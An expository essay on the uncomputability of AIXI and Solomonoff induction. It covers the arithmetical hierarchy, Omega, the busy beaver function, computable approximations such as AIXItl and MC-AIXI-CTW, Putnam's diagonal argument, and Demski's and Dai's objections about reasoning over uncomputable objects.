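# AIXI's uncomputability, and whether its approximations can reason about uncomputable objects

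## What Solomonoff induction, AIXI and uncomputability are

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 to answer the theoretical question of how an agent with unlimited computing power should act in a world it knows nothing about. AIXI combines Solomonoff induction with sequential decision theory. Solomonoff induction, which dates from the 1960s, is a method of prediction that uses every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. Sequential decision theory is the mathematics of choosing actions whose rewards may come later. No computer can run either Solomonoff induction or AIXI exactly, because both depend on facts that no program can work out in general. Researchers use AIXI as an ideal to compare real programs against.

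AIXI's hypotheses about the world are, roughly speaking, all programs. Mathematicians talk fluently about objects that no program can produce. Whether AIXI, or an ordinary program that approximates it, could do the same depends on what those objects are and what counts as reasoning about them.

### Programs that never stop

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a program. Its head moves along a tape of 0s and 1s, following a finite table of rules. In an example from Quanta Magazine's *With Fifth Busy Beaver, Researchers Approach Computation’s Limits*, a machine that reads a 0 writes a 1, moves one step right and switches to rule C. One special rule makes the machine stop. A universal machine takes another machine's rules as data and imitates it, as a laptop runs whatever software is installed on it. A function or sequence is computable if some program always finishes with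 the correct value for any given input or position.

A machine may also never reach its stopping rule. The halting problem is the task of deciding, for any program, whether it ever stops, and no program can do this for all programs. To see why, suppose a program H could take the text of any program p and any input x, always finish, and correctly output whether p stops on x. Then we could write a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses H to check whether p stops when given its own text as input. If H outputs "stops", D loops forever. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops. When D is run on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs, so H is wrong about D and cannot exist as described. A halting box (usually called a "halting oracle" in the literature) is an imagined device that does what H could not.

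An ordinary program can still settle on the right answer to whether a program p halts. It guesses that p runs forever, runs p, and changes its guess if p stops. It changes its answer at most once, but there is no general way to tell when the answer is final. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2017) give the general definition: a function f is limit computable if some computable function φ(x, k) approaches f(x) as k grows. They compare φ to an "anytime algorithm", which a user can interrupt at any moment for a preliminary answer, without knowing how good that answer is. If the estimates never decrease as k grows, f is lower semicomputable. Some problems are not even limit computable, and the arithmetical hierarchy ranks them by how many levels of halting box are needed to solve them.

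### The busy beaver function and Omega

Two uncomputable objects come up often in this subject. One is the busy beaver function, BB(n), which is the largest number of steps that any halting machine with n states can take when started on a tape of zeros (a state is one row of the rule table). The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced it in 1962 as a simple example of an uncomputable function. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) explain why it is uncomputable in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, where they call it S(n). Anyone who could compute BB(n) could run an n-state machine for that many steps, and if it was still running, they would know it would never stop. Any computable upper bound on BB could be used in the same way, so no computable function stays above BB for all n.

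People can still find particular values. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Blanchard and colleagues proved that BB(5) is 47,176,870, using proof-checking software to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops. BB(6) is unknown, and according to the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)*, finding it will require solving a number problem similar to the Collatz conjecture. It is already known to exceed a tower of 2s (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on) whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 2s. One 748-state machine stops only if it finds a contradiction in ZF, a standard axiom system for set theory. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so, as Blanchard and colleagues explain, it cannot prove the value of BB(748).

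The other object is Chaitin's constant, or Omega: the probability that a universal machine halts if coin flips supply its program. Barmpalias (2017), in *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega*, writes it as

Ω = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p that halt,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. The machine has to recognise where its program ends, so no program is the beginning of another and the sum cannot exceed 1. Each universal machine has its own Omega.

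Omega is lower semicomputable because a computation can approach it from below, by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−ℓ(p)) to a total whenever a program p halts. Chaitin discovered that the first n bits of Omega are enough to solve the halting problem for every program of up to n bits (Tadaki, 2009, *Chaitin Ω numbers and halting problems*). Once the running total reaches the number given by those n bits, it is less than 2^(−n) short of Omega. A program of n bits or fewer that halted later would add at least 2^(−n), so any such program still running will never halt. Barmpalias mentions a calculation by Calude and colleagues that, for one concrete machine, the first 7,780 bits contain the answer to the Riemann hypothesis, although extracting it would take an absurdly long computation.

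### The universal prior

Solomonoff's method uses the same coin-flipping machine but looks at what it prints. The machine reads its program from a one-way input tape and writes on an output tape from which it can erase nothing. (The technical name is a monotone Turing machine.) The universal prior, M, gives each string x the probability that the output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over programs p whose output begins with x.

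Each p in the sum is minimal, meaning that the machine has read exactly p by the time it finishes writing x. Solomonoff induction predicts the next symbol by conditioning on the data x, so the probability that symbol a follows x is M(xa) / M(x).

Short programs account for most of the sum, which ties M to Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million 1s has a small K, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a K of about a million. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, gives the relation as M(x) ≈ 2^(−K(x)), or more exactly that −log₂ M(x) and K(x) differ by at most a term of the order of the logarithm of x's length. A predictor's total log loss in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed data, so −log₂ M(x) is also M's log loss on x.

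A toy machine with six programs shows the arithmetic.

| Program | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/4 | 000000… |
| 01 | 1/4 | 111111… |
| 10 | 1/4 | 010101… |
| 110 | 1/8 | 011111… |
| 1110 | 1/16 | 0101, then 1s forever |
| 1111 | 1/16 | 0101, then nothing, though the machine keeps running |

Before any data, the weights add up to 1. Suppose the first symbol is 0. This eliminates program 01, so M(0) = 3/4. The second symbol is 1, which eliminates program 00, so M(01) = 1/2. The next two symbols, 0 and 1, eliminate program 110, so M(0101) = 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16 = 3/8. Only program 10 continues with a 0, so the probability that the next symbol is 0 is (1/4) / (3/8) = 2/3. Only program 1110 continues with a 1, so the probability of a 1 is (1/16) / (3/8) = 1/6.

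If the pattern 0101… continues forever, the total log loss reaches 2 bits at the fifth symbol and never grows again. This is also the length of program 10. In general, if a program p of length ℓ(p) prints the whole sequence, M gives every beginning of it a probability of at least 2^(−ℓ(p)), so the total log loss never exceeds ℓ(p).

The two probabilities above add up to 5/6. The remaining 1/6 belongs to program 1111, which produces no more output. Such programs make M a semimeasure, meaning that the probabilities of a string's continuations may add up to less than the probability of the string itself. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes two ways to treat the shortfall: as the probability that the sequence ends here, or as a defect to repair by rescaling, which gives 4/5 and 1/5 in the toy case. One can cross program 1111 out of the toy table, but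 on a universal machine it is impossible in general to remove all such programs, because no program can distinguish every one of them from a program that is merely slow.

The same fact makes M lower semicomputable but not computable. M is lower semicomputable because running all programs in parallel, and adding each one's weight once it has printed x, gives estimates of M(x) that only rise.

### What the hypothesis class contains

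M is a sum over programs, and it can also be written as a weighted average of probabilistic hypotheses about the data. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) defines this average as Σ 2^(−K(i)) σᵢ(x), where σ₁, σ₂ and so on is a list of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, and notes that it agrees with M up to a constant factor. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) restates the result that priors built from monotone machines correspond directly to this class. So the hypothesis class, meaning the possible data sources with a prior probability above zero, is the set of all lower semicomputable semimeasures. It includes every computable sequence, every random process whose probabilities some program can compute to any desired accuracy, and the processes that may stop producing data.

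A computable source can produce uncomputable data, because only its probabilities have to be computable. A fair coin is in the class, and the infinite sequence it produces is uncomputable with probability 1, since there are uncountably many sequences and only countably many programs to compute them.

Although "lower semicomputable" is in general a weaker condition than "computable", Leike and Hutter cite the result that any lower semicomputable probability measure is computable. The probabilities of 0 and of 1 must add up to a known total, so a rising lower bound on one gives a falling upper bound on the other, and the two bounds converge on the true value. The class therefore contains no hypothesis that assigns probability 1 to the full sequence of a halting box's answers. M still gives positive probability to every finite run of such answers, because for any finite string there is a program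 that prints it.

### The convergence theorem

The main reason to take M seriously is a theorem that Solomonoff published in 1978. Let the data be binary and come from a computable probability measure μ. At each step compare M's probability that the next symbol is a 1 with the true probability under μ, and square the gap. Summed over all time, the expected total is at most

K(μ) · ln √2, or about 0.35 · K(μ),

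where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ. An infinite sum with a finite total needs terms that shrink to nothing, so M's predictions converge to the true probabilities (with probability 1). The proof rests on dominance, the fact that M never gives any data less than a fixed fraction of the probability μ gives it.

The bound also limits how many large errors M makes. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the total expected squared error is at most about 347, so the expected number of steps at which M is off by 0.1 or more is at most about 35,000. That is very few for an infinite sequence, but the bound doesn't determine when those errors occur. Meulemans and colleagues use a 1962 theorem of Blackwell and Dubins to derive a stronger kind of convergence, in which M's predictions about the entire future, not only the next symbol, approach the true probabilities.

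These results apply only when μ is computable (or at least lower semicomputable, in the version of Meulemans and colleagues). Hutter writes in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* that Solomonoff's predictor competes with any other, "but only in expectation for environments with computable distribution". The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether the predictor will succeed or fail on data from a halting box.

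### How AIXI chooses

Solomonoff induction only watches. AIXI acts, in cycles numbered from 1 to some final cycle m. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ and receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. Hutter fits the whole rule on one line:

aₖ = argmax{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ{q} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The braces contain what varies, and the last sum runs over the programs q that, given the actions a₁ to aₘ, print exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward from now until the end, assuming it makes the best choices later on. The expectation averages over every program that reproduces the history so far, weighting each by 2^(−length).

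The formula is easiest to read from right to left. For each possible complete future, AIXI adds up the weights of the programs that fit both the real past and that future, then multiplies the total by the reward the future contains. It sums the results over everything the environment might send in the final cycle and picks the best final action. It then steps back one cycle at a time, doing the same at each, until only the present action is left to choose. Maximising and summing alternate because AIXI will have seen more by the time it makes its later choices.

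Suppose one cycle remains and only two programs are still consistent with AIXI's history. A 3-bit program gives a reward of 1 for "left" and 0 for "right", and a 5-bit program gives 0 for "left" and 10 for "right". Left scores 1/8 and right scores 10/32, so AIXI chooses right, even though it considers the 5-bit program only a quarter as likely as the 3-bit one.

AIXI uses the same hypothesis class as M, adapted to an agent that acts. Each hypothesis takes a sequence of actions and returns a lower semicomputable semimeasure over observations and rewards, and what the agent perceives cannot depend on its later actions. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the class as "all computable environments", which is fine as shorthand, but the exact class is somewhat wider. AIXI is uncomputable, and Leike and Hutter proved that it is not even limit computable.

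### Three things "reasoning about" can mean

An agent might reason about an uncomputable object by predicting its values, by representing it as a hypothesis about the world, or by proving facts about it. These are very different tasks, as Omega illustrates, but people who argue over AIXI often conflate them.

In the prediction task, an agent sees the binary digits of Omega one at a time and must assign a probability to each before seeing it. Chaitin proved that Omega is algorithmically random, which, as Barmpalias explains, means that no effective betting strategy succeeds against its digits and no effective method compresses them. The first n digits therefore have a K of at least n, give or take a constant. Since M's log loss follows K closely, Solomonoff induction's loss is close to one bit per digit in the long run. Assigning probability 1/2 to every digit gives a loss of exactly one bit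 per digit.

Whether M can represent Omega depends on whether its hypothesis class contains "these are the digits of Omega". It does not, because that hypothesis would be a measure that gives Omega's digits probability 1, and such a measure would have to be computable, which would make the digits computable. A program can approach Omega from below, but its estimates may change digits it has already printed. When an estimate climbs from 0.0111 to 0.1000, all four digits change, and a machine that has printed 0111 on a tape it cannot erase cannot correct them. The class does contain the fair coin, which predicts the digits about as well as anything else in M but is a quite different hypothesis about where they come from.

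Barmpalias reports two limits on proving what the bits of Omega are. Chaitin proved that any formal system can determine only finitely many of them, and Robert Solovay constructed a universal machine for whose Omega the usual axioms of set theory cannot determine even one. Many other facts about Omega have ordinary proofs, including that it is irrational, that a program can approach it from below, and that its first n bits settle the halting problem for programs of up to n bits. Because a proof is a finite text that a machine can check, a program that lists the consequences of the axioms of set theory will eventually print all three facts, without having to predict the next bit of Omega.

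## How uncomputable AIXI is, and what its approximations preserve

No program can run AIXI exactly. A program can approach any limit computable agent, but no agent above that level. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, therefore treat limit computability as the minimum requirement for an ideal agent. In their view, an agent that doesn't meet it would be useless as a guide to practical research.

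### The levels of the hierarchy

The arithmetical hierarchy sorts yes-or-no questions by how many times "there is" and "for all" must alternate before a condition that a program can check. "Does program p stop?" needs only one such phrase, because it means "there is a number k such that p stops within k steps". Questions of this form make up the level Σ1, and their negations make up Π1. "Does p stop on every input?" needs two, because it means "for all inputs i, there is a k such that p stops on i within k steps". It is in Π2, and its negation, which begins with "there is", is in Σ2. Each further alternation adds a level.

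A question is in Δn if it can be written both as a Σn statement and as a Πn statement. The Δ1 questions are the computable ones, and the Δ2 questions are the limit computable ones. A halting box moves a machine up one level, so a program with such a box could answer every Δ2 question outright. It still could not answer some Π2 questions, such as whether a program p stops on every input.

Classifying a number such as M(x) means classifying the question of whether it exceeds a given fraction. For an agent, the question is whether it takes a given action after a given history. The table gives Leike and Hutter's classifications of Solomonoff induction and AIXI, for an agent that has an unlimited future and discounts later rewards so that their total stays finite. An "ε-optimal" agent's expected reward is always within ε of the best possible. AIXI has been defined with two different value functions,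 which are rules for turning an action's possible futures into a single number.

| Object | No higher than | Proven lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| M(x) | Σ1 | not computable |
| M's probability for the next symbol | Δ2 | neither Σ1 nor Π1 |
| AIXI, original value function | Δ4 | as hard as any Π2 question* |
| ε-optimal AIXI, original value function | Δ3 | as hard as any Π2 question* |
| AIXI, revised value function | Δ3 | not computable; as hard as the halting problem* |
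| ε-optimal AIXI, revised value function | Δ2 | as hard as the halting problem* |

*For at least one choice of universal machine (and, in the ε-optimal rows, of ε).

M's prediction is one step harder to compute than M(x) because it divides one rising estimate by another. On the toy machine with six programs, if program 10 has printed 01010 while the slower programs 1110 and 1111 have printed nothing, the estimated probability that 0 follows 0101 is (1/4) / (1/4) = 1. Once the slower programs have printed 0101, the estimate drops to 2/3. On a universal machine, the estimate can rise and fall many times.

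### Ties, and worlds that end

Leike and Hutter trace AIXI's extra uncomputability to two causes. One is that AIXI has to break ties. Suppose a program keeps improving its estimates of the values of two actions, "left" and "right". If the true values differ, the estimates eventually separate and the program settles on the better action. But if the true values are equal, the estimates may swap order forever, and the program's choice may keep changing with them. Either action would be fine, but applying a rule such as "go left in a tie" requires establishing that there is a tie.

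Leike and Hutter build an environment in which it is very hard to know whether two actions are equally good. In a simplified version, going right pays 1 in every later cycle. Going left leads at random to one of infinitely many branches, and branch i pays 1 in every later cycle if a fixed program p stops on input i, and nothing otherwise. Left is worth as much as right only if p stops on every input. If an optimal agent goes left in ties, its choice therefore shows whether p stops on every input, which is a Π2 question.

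The other cause is that AIXI's original value function conditions on the agent surviving forever, so it counts only futures that never end. Some of AIXI's hypotheses are environments that may stop producing observations (the agent's counterpart of program 1111 in the toy machine). Suppose action α gives a reward of 1 and then the environment stops, while action β gives a reward of 0.01 and the environment continues forever without further reward. The original definition computes the expected reward over all histories that reach cycle m and then lets m grow. No history that begins with α gets past the first cycle, so α scores 0 and the agent takes β, giving up 99% of the available reward.

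The revised definition weights each reward by the probability of reaching it, so α scores 1. This also makes the calculation easier, because looking further ahead can only add to the running total. Under the original definition, the total can also fall when promising futures turn out to end, and a program would have to find out which environments go on forever. If AIXI has a fixed final cycle, the original definition adds no extra level.

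Leike and Hutter state without qualification in their abstract that AIXI is not limit computable. Their table supports this for the original value function with an unlimited future. For the revised value function, they place AIXI no higher than Δ3 and prove it at least as hard as the halting problem. Some limit computable functions are also that hard, so these bounds alone don't rule out a limit computable AIXI.

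### Approaching AIXI without knowing how close

Allowing an error of ε removes the problem of ties. A program can keep its current choice unless another action's estimated value is more than ε/2 higher. In a tie, the estimates eventually become too close to trigger another switch, so the program settles. The action it settles on may be worse than the best, but by at most ε. (Leike and Hutter's proof gets the same effect by comparing values on a grid with steps of ε/2.) With the revised value function, ε-optimal AIXI is therefore limit computable.

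The program eventually settles on an ε-optimal action, but there is no way to tell when it has done so. Leike and Hutter show this with a universal machine that gives a lot of weight to one particular environment. After a signal that encodes a number n, action α gives a reward of 1/2 in every later cycle. Action β gives a reward of 1 in every later cycle if program n halts, and otherwise the environment ends. For ε = 1/9, an ε-optimal agent must choose β if and only if program n halts. A program that approximates this agent would choose α while program n was still running and switch to β if program n halted.

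No computable rule can determine how long to wait before trusting α, because the necessary wait grows like the busy beaver function. An agent that acts too early in this environment can lose half the reward it could have had, which is far more than ε. So even after an approximation has run for a year, its current choice is not guaranteed to be ε-optimal, although it would eventually make an ε-optimal choice.

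### AIXItl

A computable agent has to stop calculating at some point and act, so Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs that are at most l bits long and run for at most t steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its expected reward. Before it starts acting, AIXItl searches all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps the programs proven never to overestimate their expected reward. In each cycle, it runs all the remaining programs and takes the action with the highest estimate. A program that always estimates 0 passes the test, but AIXItl won't choose its action if another program's estimate is higher.

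AIXItl does at least as well, by AIXI's own measure of expected reward, as any program within its limits that has a short enough proof. However, its running time is about 2^l · t per cycle, which means up to about 10^30 programs for l = 100. This running time also makes AIXItl far too slow to be one of its own candidates. *From AGI to ASI* notes more generally that brute-force versions of AIXI need very rapidly growing computation for linear gains in intelligence.

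In theory, AIXItl has the same hypothesis class as AIXI, because the claims it checks are about expected reward under the full universal prior over environments. Its limits apply to policies and proofs. In practice, a hypothesis influences AIXItl only if some short, fast program uses it and a short proof shows that the program doesn't overstate its expected reward.

### MC-AIXI-CTW

The best-known AIXI approximation that people have run is MC-AIXI-CTW, which Veness and colleagues published in 2011. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes how MC-AIXI-CTW replaces AIXI's prediction and planning. It predicts the next bit from the most recent ones using context tree weighting. A context tree specifies how many recent bits matter in each situation, up to a maximum depth. The method averages over all such trees in time proportional to the depth. For planning, MC-AIXI-CTW uses Monte Carlo tree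 search, which samples possible futures instead of adding them all up. The same paper also presents a newer agent, AIQI-CTW, which uses the same kind of trees, and compares the two agents with planning horizons of 2 to 12 cycles.

The hypothesis class here is much smaller than AIXI's. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, note that context tree weighting is universal only for sources whose next symbol depends on a limited number of recent symbols. The sequence

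1 0 1 00 1 000 1 0000 1 …

shows how little that covers. A short program prints it, so M's total log loss on it is finite. A tree of depth 24, however, sees the same 24 zeros at every point late in a long run and cannot tell when the next 1 is due. It learns that 1s become rarer, so each one surprises it more than the last. By the thousandth run, a 1 costs it about 9 bits, and the total grows without limit.

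A prior contains a particular infinite sequence as a hypothesis only if the probability it gives to the sequence's first n symbols stays above some fixed positive number as n grows. Context tree weighting gives every finite string a positive probability, but for the sequence above this probability shrinks to zero as n grows, so the sequence is not in its hypothesis class.

### Neural networks trained on random programs

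Grau-Moya and colleagues took a different approach in 2024, training neural networks to imitate Solomonoff induction. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran them, and trained networks to predict the output symbol by symbol. If a network learned this task perfectly, its predictions would match those of a bounded version of the universal prior:

M(s,L,n)(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over programs p of at most L bits that print x within s steps,

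where no output is longer than n symbols. As s, L and n grow, this rises to M(x). In the experiments s was 1,000 and n was 256, and each program had 200 memory cells.

The larger networks did better, and the largest Transformer matched context tree weighting on sources with limited memory, where context tree weighting is optimal. Training on random programs also helped Transformers a little on a separate set of algorithmic tasks. On the program data, all the networks had a lower loss than an upper bound on Solomonoff induction's loss. The researchers call that bound "rather loose", so this doesn't mean that the networks outperformed Solomonoff induction. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the Transformers trained on limited-memory sources failed, while the LSTM, another type of network, did better.

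The training therefore aims at a hypothesis class that is a finite set of programs with short outputs, and a trained network is not guaranteed to have exactly that class. Grau-Moya and colleagues write that they cannot guarantee that their networks mimic the universality of Solomonoff induction.

Later work varies the source of the programs. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) passes random data repeatedly through randomly initialised networks and proves that the result approaches a universal distribution in the limit. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), a generator produces the programs, again in a universal language. That language can express any computable source, but each run has limited resources and a bounded output, so the method is still restricted to computations that need few resources.

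Researchers disagree about whether large language models, which learn from human text, also approximate Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues that they do. It describes a trained model's ways of reproducing a text x as programs, and sums 2^(−length) over them to get a quantity that never exceeds M(x). But this doesn't show that the two are close, because the sum over any selection of M's programs is at most M(x), even if the selection omits nearly all of them. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that predicting text well does not establish that a network weights programs by 2^(−length). That seems right, since context tree weighting also predicts many sources well without considering general programs.

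### Every computable predictor has a blind spot

All these approximations necessarily fall short of M because they are computable. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a philosophical overview, calls a predictor universally reliable if its predictions converge to the true probabilities for every computable source. M is universally reliable, but the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963, with a diagonal argument, that no computable predictor can be.

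Let p be a computable predictor that outputs its probabilities as exact fractions. We can construct a sequence D one bit at a time by running p on the bits so far and choosing whichever next bit p considers less likely, or 0 if the two are tied. For instance, if p always gives each bit probability 1/2, D is 0000…, which p never learns to predict. D is computable because p is. But p never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2, so its log loss is at least one bit at every step.

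M does far better than p on D. A program for D consists of p plus a few lines of code, so M's total log loss on D is at most the length of p plus a constant. If p takes up one megabyte, p's loss after a billion symbols is at least a billion bits, while M's never exceeds about 8 million bits plus the constant. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses the same construction to prove that M is uncomputable. If M were computable, the D built against M would be computable too. The probability M gives to the beginnings of D would then have to at least halve with every symbol and also stay above a fixed positive number, which is impossible.

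Agents have the same problem. For any computable policy, there is a computable environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent follows the policy, and a reward of 1 at every step once the agent deviates. An agent with that policy never gets any reward, although a single different action would have been enough to get it.

Shane Legg proved in 2006 that a predictor must itself be complex to learn all computable sequences up to a high level of complexity. Suppose a predictor p eventually predicts every computable sequence of complexity up to n. The sequence D, which always does the opposite of what p predicts, must then have a complexity above n, because p fails on it. But D's complexity is at most that of p plus a constant, so p's complexity is at least n minus that constant. Legg also proved that predictors of this strength exist for every n, but that any given formal system can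 prove particular predictors are this strong only up to some finite n. Otherwise, a short program could search for a proof that some predictor was strong enough for an enormous n, and output the first such predictor it found. That predictor would then have a short description, which contradicts the lower bound.

### How much a small error costs

We can't tell from these results how often an approximation will go wrong. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studies a predictor whose expected log loss is at most η bits above the minimum when the data come from a universal mixture of computable sources. Its total squared error, averaged over sources according to their prior weight, exceeds that of exact Solomonoff induction by only about η. But for an individual source μ, the excess can be on the order of η · 2^K(μ).

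Their construction takes a sequence whose beginning has a probability of 2^(−20), about one in a million, under the mixture. After this beginning appears, the predictor's next 10,485 predictions are coin flips. The mixture produces this beginning so rarely that the change adds at most 0.01 bits to the expected loss, but if the data are that sequence, the predictor guesses blindly 10,485 times. Li and Teng also show that a moderate change in the mix of sources does limited harm. If no source becomes more than C times as common as it was in training, the error is of the order of log C + C · η.

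By Li and Teng's theorem, a predictor that stays within any finite η of the universal mixture has a finite total error on every computable source. But by Putnam's argument, every computable predictor has an infinite total error on its own D, so none can stay within a finite η over an unlimited sequence. The comparison makes sense for a computable predictor only over a fixed number of symbols, which is how people train networks anyway.

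### Whether approximations agree with each other

The philosopher Sven Neth uses Putnam's argument to pose a dilemma for anyone who recommends Solomonoff induction. M depends on the choice of universal machine. On one machine, the shortest programs that start by printing thirty 0s may keep printing 0s, while on another they may switch to 1s. Defenders answer that the choice matters only in the short run, because every version of M dominates every other and their predictions converge as data come in. They answer the separate complaint that M is uncomputable by pointing to computable approximations. Neth objects that the two answers don't work together, because computable approximations need not converge with each other.

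For example, let p be a computable approximation and D the sequence it fails on. Let p′ be the average of p and a hypothesis that assigns D probability 1. Both p and p′ are computable. Suppose the data follow D. After ten bits, p′ gives a probability of over 99.9% to the data continuing along D forever, while p always gives this probability zero. More data increase the disagreement. Defenders must therefore choose between a prior that nobody can use and approximations whose differences may never disappear.

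One possible reply is to accept only approximations that agree on which sequences have probability zero. These would converge, but they would all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, and Solomonoff's method was meant to avoid such assumptions. Allowing approximations to be semimeasures, as M is, doesn't help. The probabilities that the next bit is 0 and that it is 1 still add up to at most 1, so one of them is at most 1/2 and Putnam's construction still works.

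A defender could also say that M itself is the agent's prior and that the approximations are only tools for calculating it, but Neth doubts that a physical agent can hold an uncomputable prior in any meaningful sense. An agent that improves its approximations on a fixed schedule, say by running every program for twice as long at each step, is still a single computable predictor with its own D. Its estimates of M for any one string converge given unlimited time, but a predictor has to answer before the next symbol arrives.

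The most promising reply is to give up the claim to universality. Suppose two approximations both give positive weight to every source that some program can simulate within a certain time limit. If the data come from one of those sources, both predictors converge to the true probabilities and therefore to each other. Their own diagonal sequences lie outside this class, since both predictors succeed on everything inside it. This guarantee may be all that practical prediction requires, but it assumes that the world can be simulated within the time limit, which is much stronger than assuming it is computable.

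## The view that people can conceive of things AIXI cannot

Solomonoff induction assumes, roughly, that some program can compute the true probabilities of the data. People can describe worlds where no program can do this, and some critics conclude that AIXI considers fewer possibilities than people do. Abram Demski and Wei Dai developed this objection in blog posts and mailing-list messages between 2005 and 2010.

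### Definable but not computable

In the October 2007 post *Why Turing Machines Aren't the Most General Type of Model*, Demski, a researcher in AI theory, argued that an AI should be able to use any definable model of the world, not only computable ones. A model is definable if a precise description picks it out, whether or not a program can produce it. His example is the set of all numbers that programs smaller than 100 kilobytes can print. If we ran every such program and recorded its output, some would never finish, so whenever we stopped, the list might still lack a number.

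The example needs a correction, because the set is computable by the usual definition. There are only finitely many programs under 100 kilobytes, so the set is finite, and some program with the complete list built in would print it, though perhaps nobody could ever identify that program. However, no program can produce the right list for every size limit. Only an infinite collection of questions can be uncomputable, which is a problem for the critics later, because nobody ever observes more than finitely many answers.

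Demski wanted an AI to have such models because physicists and mathematicians use them "all the time". He considered this a basic human faculty, necessary for understanding the universe. He also found it ironic that most theories that restrict an AI to computable models are themselves uncomputable, as AIXI is. A person can understand the general principle behind such a theory, but Demski wrote that an AI built on it would be "incapable of comprehending the concepts behind its construction".

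The irony applies only partly to Solomonoff induction. The universal prior M is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so it belongs to its own hypothesis class, and the hypothesis that the data come from a universal machine fed with coin flips has positive weight. The class does not contain a source that prints M's exact predictions, because those predictions are limit computable but not computable. Solomonoff induction can therefore represent the universal prior as a source of data, but not a perfect Solomonoff predictor as an object in the world.

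Demski thought an AI could avoid the problem by using models stated in formal logic, so he did not conclude that computers cannot think as people do. In a 2008 message to a mailing list on artificial general intelligence, he added that he wanted an AI to reason coherently about uncomputable concepts, as people can. He was not asking it to compute them, which people can't do either. A program's failure to solve the halting problem is therefore no evidence for his view. He needs a case where a person can reason sensibly about an uncomputable object and the program cannot.

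Someone might object that a claim about uncomputable objects is meaningless if no finite set of observations could settle it. Demski discussed this in *Somewhat Broader Definition of Meaning* (2008), which works through increasingly broad definitions of meaning. Under the narrowest, a sentence has meaning if some computation can always determine from finitely many observations whether it is true. A slightly broader definition requires only that a computation would confirm the sentence if it were true, or would refute it if it were false.

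The sentence "this box answers every halting question correctly" fails even the wider test. If the box wrongly outputs "runs forever" for a program p, running p will eventually expose the mistake because p will stop, but if the box wrongly outputs "stops", running p will never expose it. Finite checking can't confirm the sentence either, because the sentence covers infinitely many programs. In the arithmetical hierarchy, it is a Π2 claim about the box's answers.

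Demski's widest definition allows the computation to use the truth values of other meaningful sentences, even infinitely many of them. "Program p stops" is meaningful for each p, because running p would confirm it if it were true. Given all of those truth values, a search for the box's mistakes would find one if there were any, so the sentence about the box is meaningful under this definition. Demski also considered the objection that a person with a finite life only has finite data. He replied that although our lives are finite, their length has no limit fixed in advance.

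### Dai's alien box

The computer engineer Wei Dai had already presented the objection as a story in *is induction unformalizable?* (2005). Aliens contact Earth and announce that some laws of physics are uncomputable. They sell sealed halting boxes that answer one question an hour, and they provide a free sample. Scientists test the sample in every way they can think of and find no evidence against the aliens' claim. Many people are ready to buy. But the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud, which uses the universal prior and a rule for weighing observers, forbids the purchase. It gives halting boxes a probability of zero, so it declares that the sample answered correctly by pure chance.

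The argument behind the story has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A reasoner with the universal prior gives probability zero to the hypothesis that the box answers every halting question correctly.
2. No evidence can raise a probability of zero.
3. People who tested the box for long enough would come to believe that it was a halting box, and this would be reasonable.
4. Therefore, the universal prior does not fully capture what people mean by induction.

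Premise 2 follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds of a hypothesis by a factor that depends on the evidence. Suppose a hypothesis starts at odds of one to a billion and makes each correct answer twice as likely as its rivals do. After 30 correct answers its odds are about even, because 2^30 is slightly more than a billion. A hypothesis that starts at odds of zero stays at zero after any number of answers.

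Premise 1 is also correct, since M's hypothesis class contains no source that prints all of the box's answers, but the AI in the story draws the wrong conclusion from it. A box that answers one question an hour gives about 8,800 answers in a year, and some program prints exactly those answers. Another might run each queried program for an enormous number of steps and output "runs forever" if it was still going. A reasoner with the universal prior would attribute the box's record to programs like these, not to chance, and could use them to predict further answers, though it would disagree with the public about what is inside the box.

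Premise 3 is the most open to dispute. When the box outputs "stops", the scientists can confirm the answer by running the program, but only if it stops while they are still waiting. Some six-state machine stops after more steps than the tower of 2s mentioned earlier, so they could confirm its answer only by a proof. When the box outputs "runs forever", running the program can refute the answer but never confirm it, so they again need a proof. Every answer they manage to check is therefore one that a computer could have found by running programs and searching for proofs. A fast enough computer of this kind would pass all the same tests as the box.

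This makes it doubtful that the scientists should become confident that they have a true halting box. But Dai's argument requires only that a reasonable person would give the aliens' claim some probability above zero, and would raise that probability as the correct answers accumulated. People seem to me to reason this way, and it is hard to see what would justify ruling out the claim before any testing.

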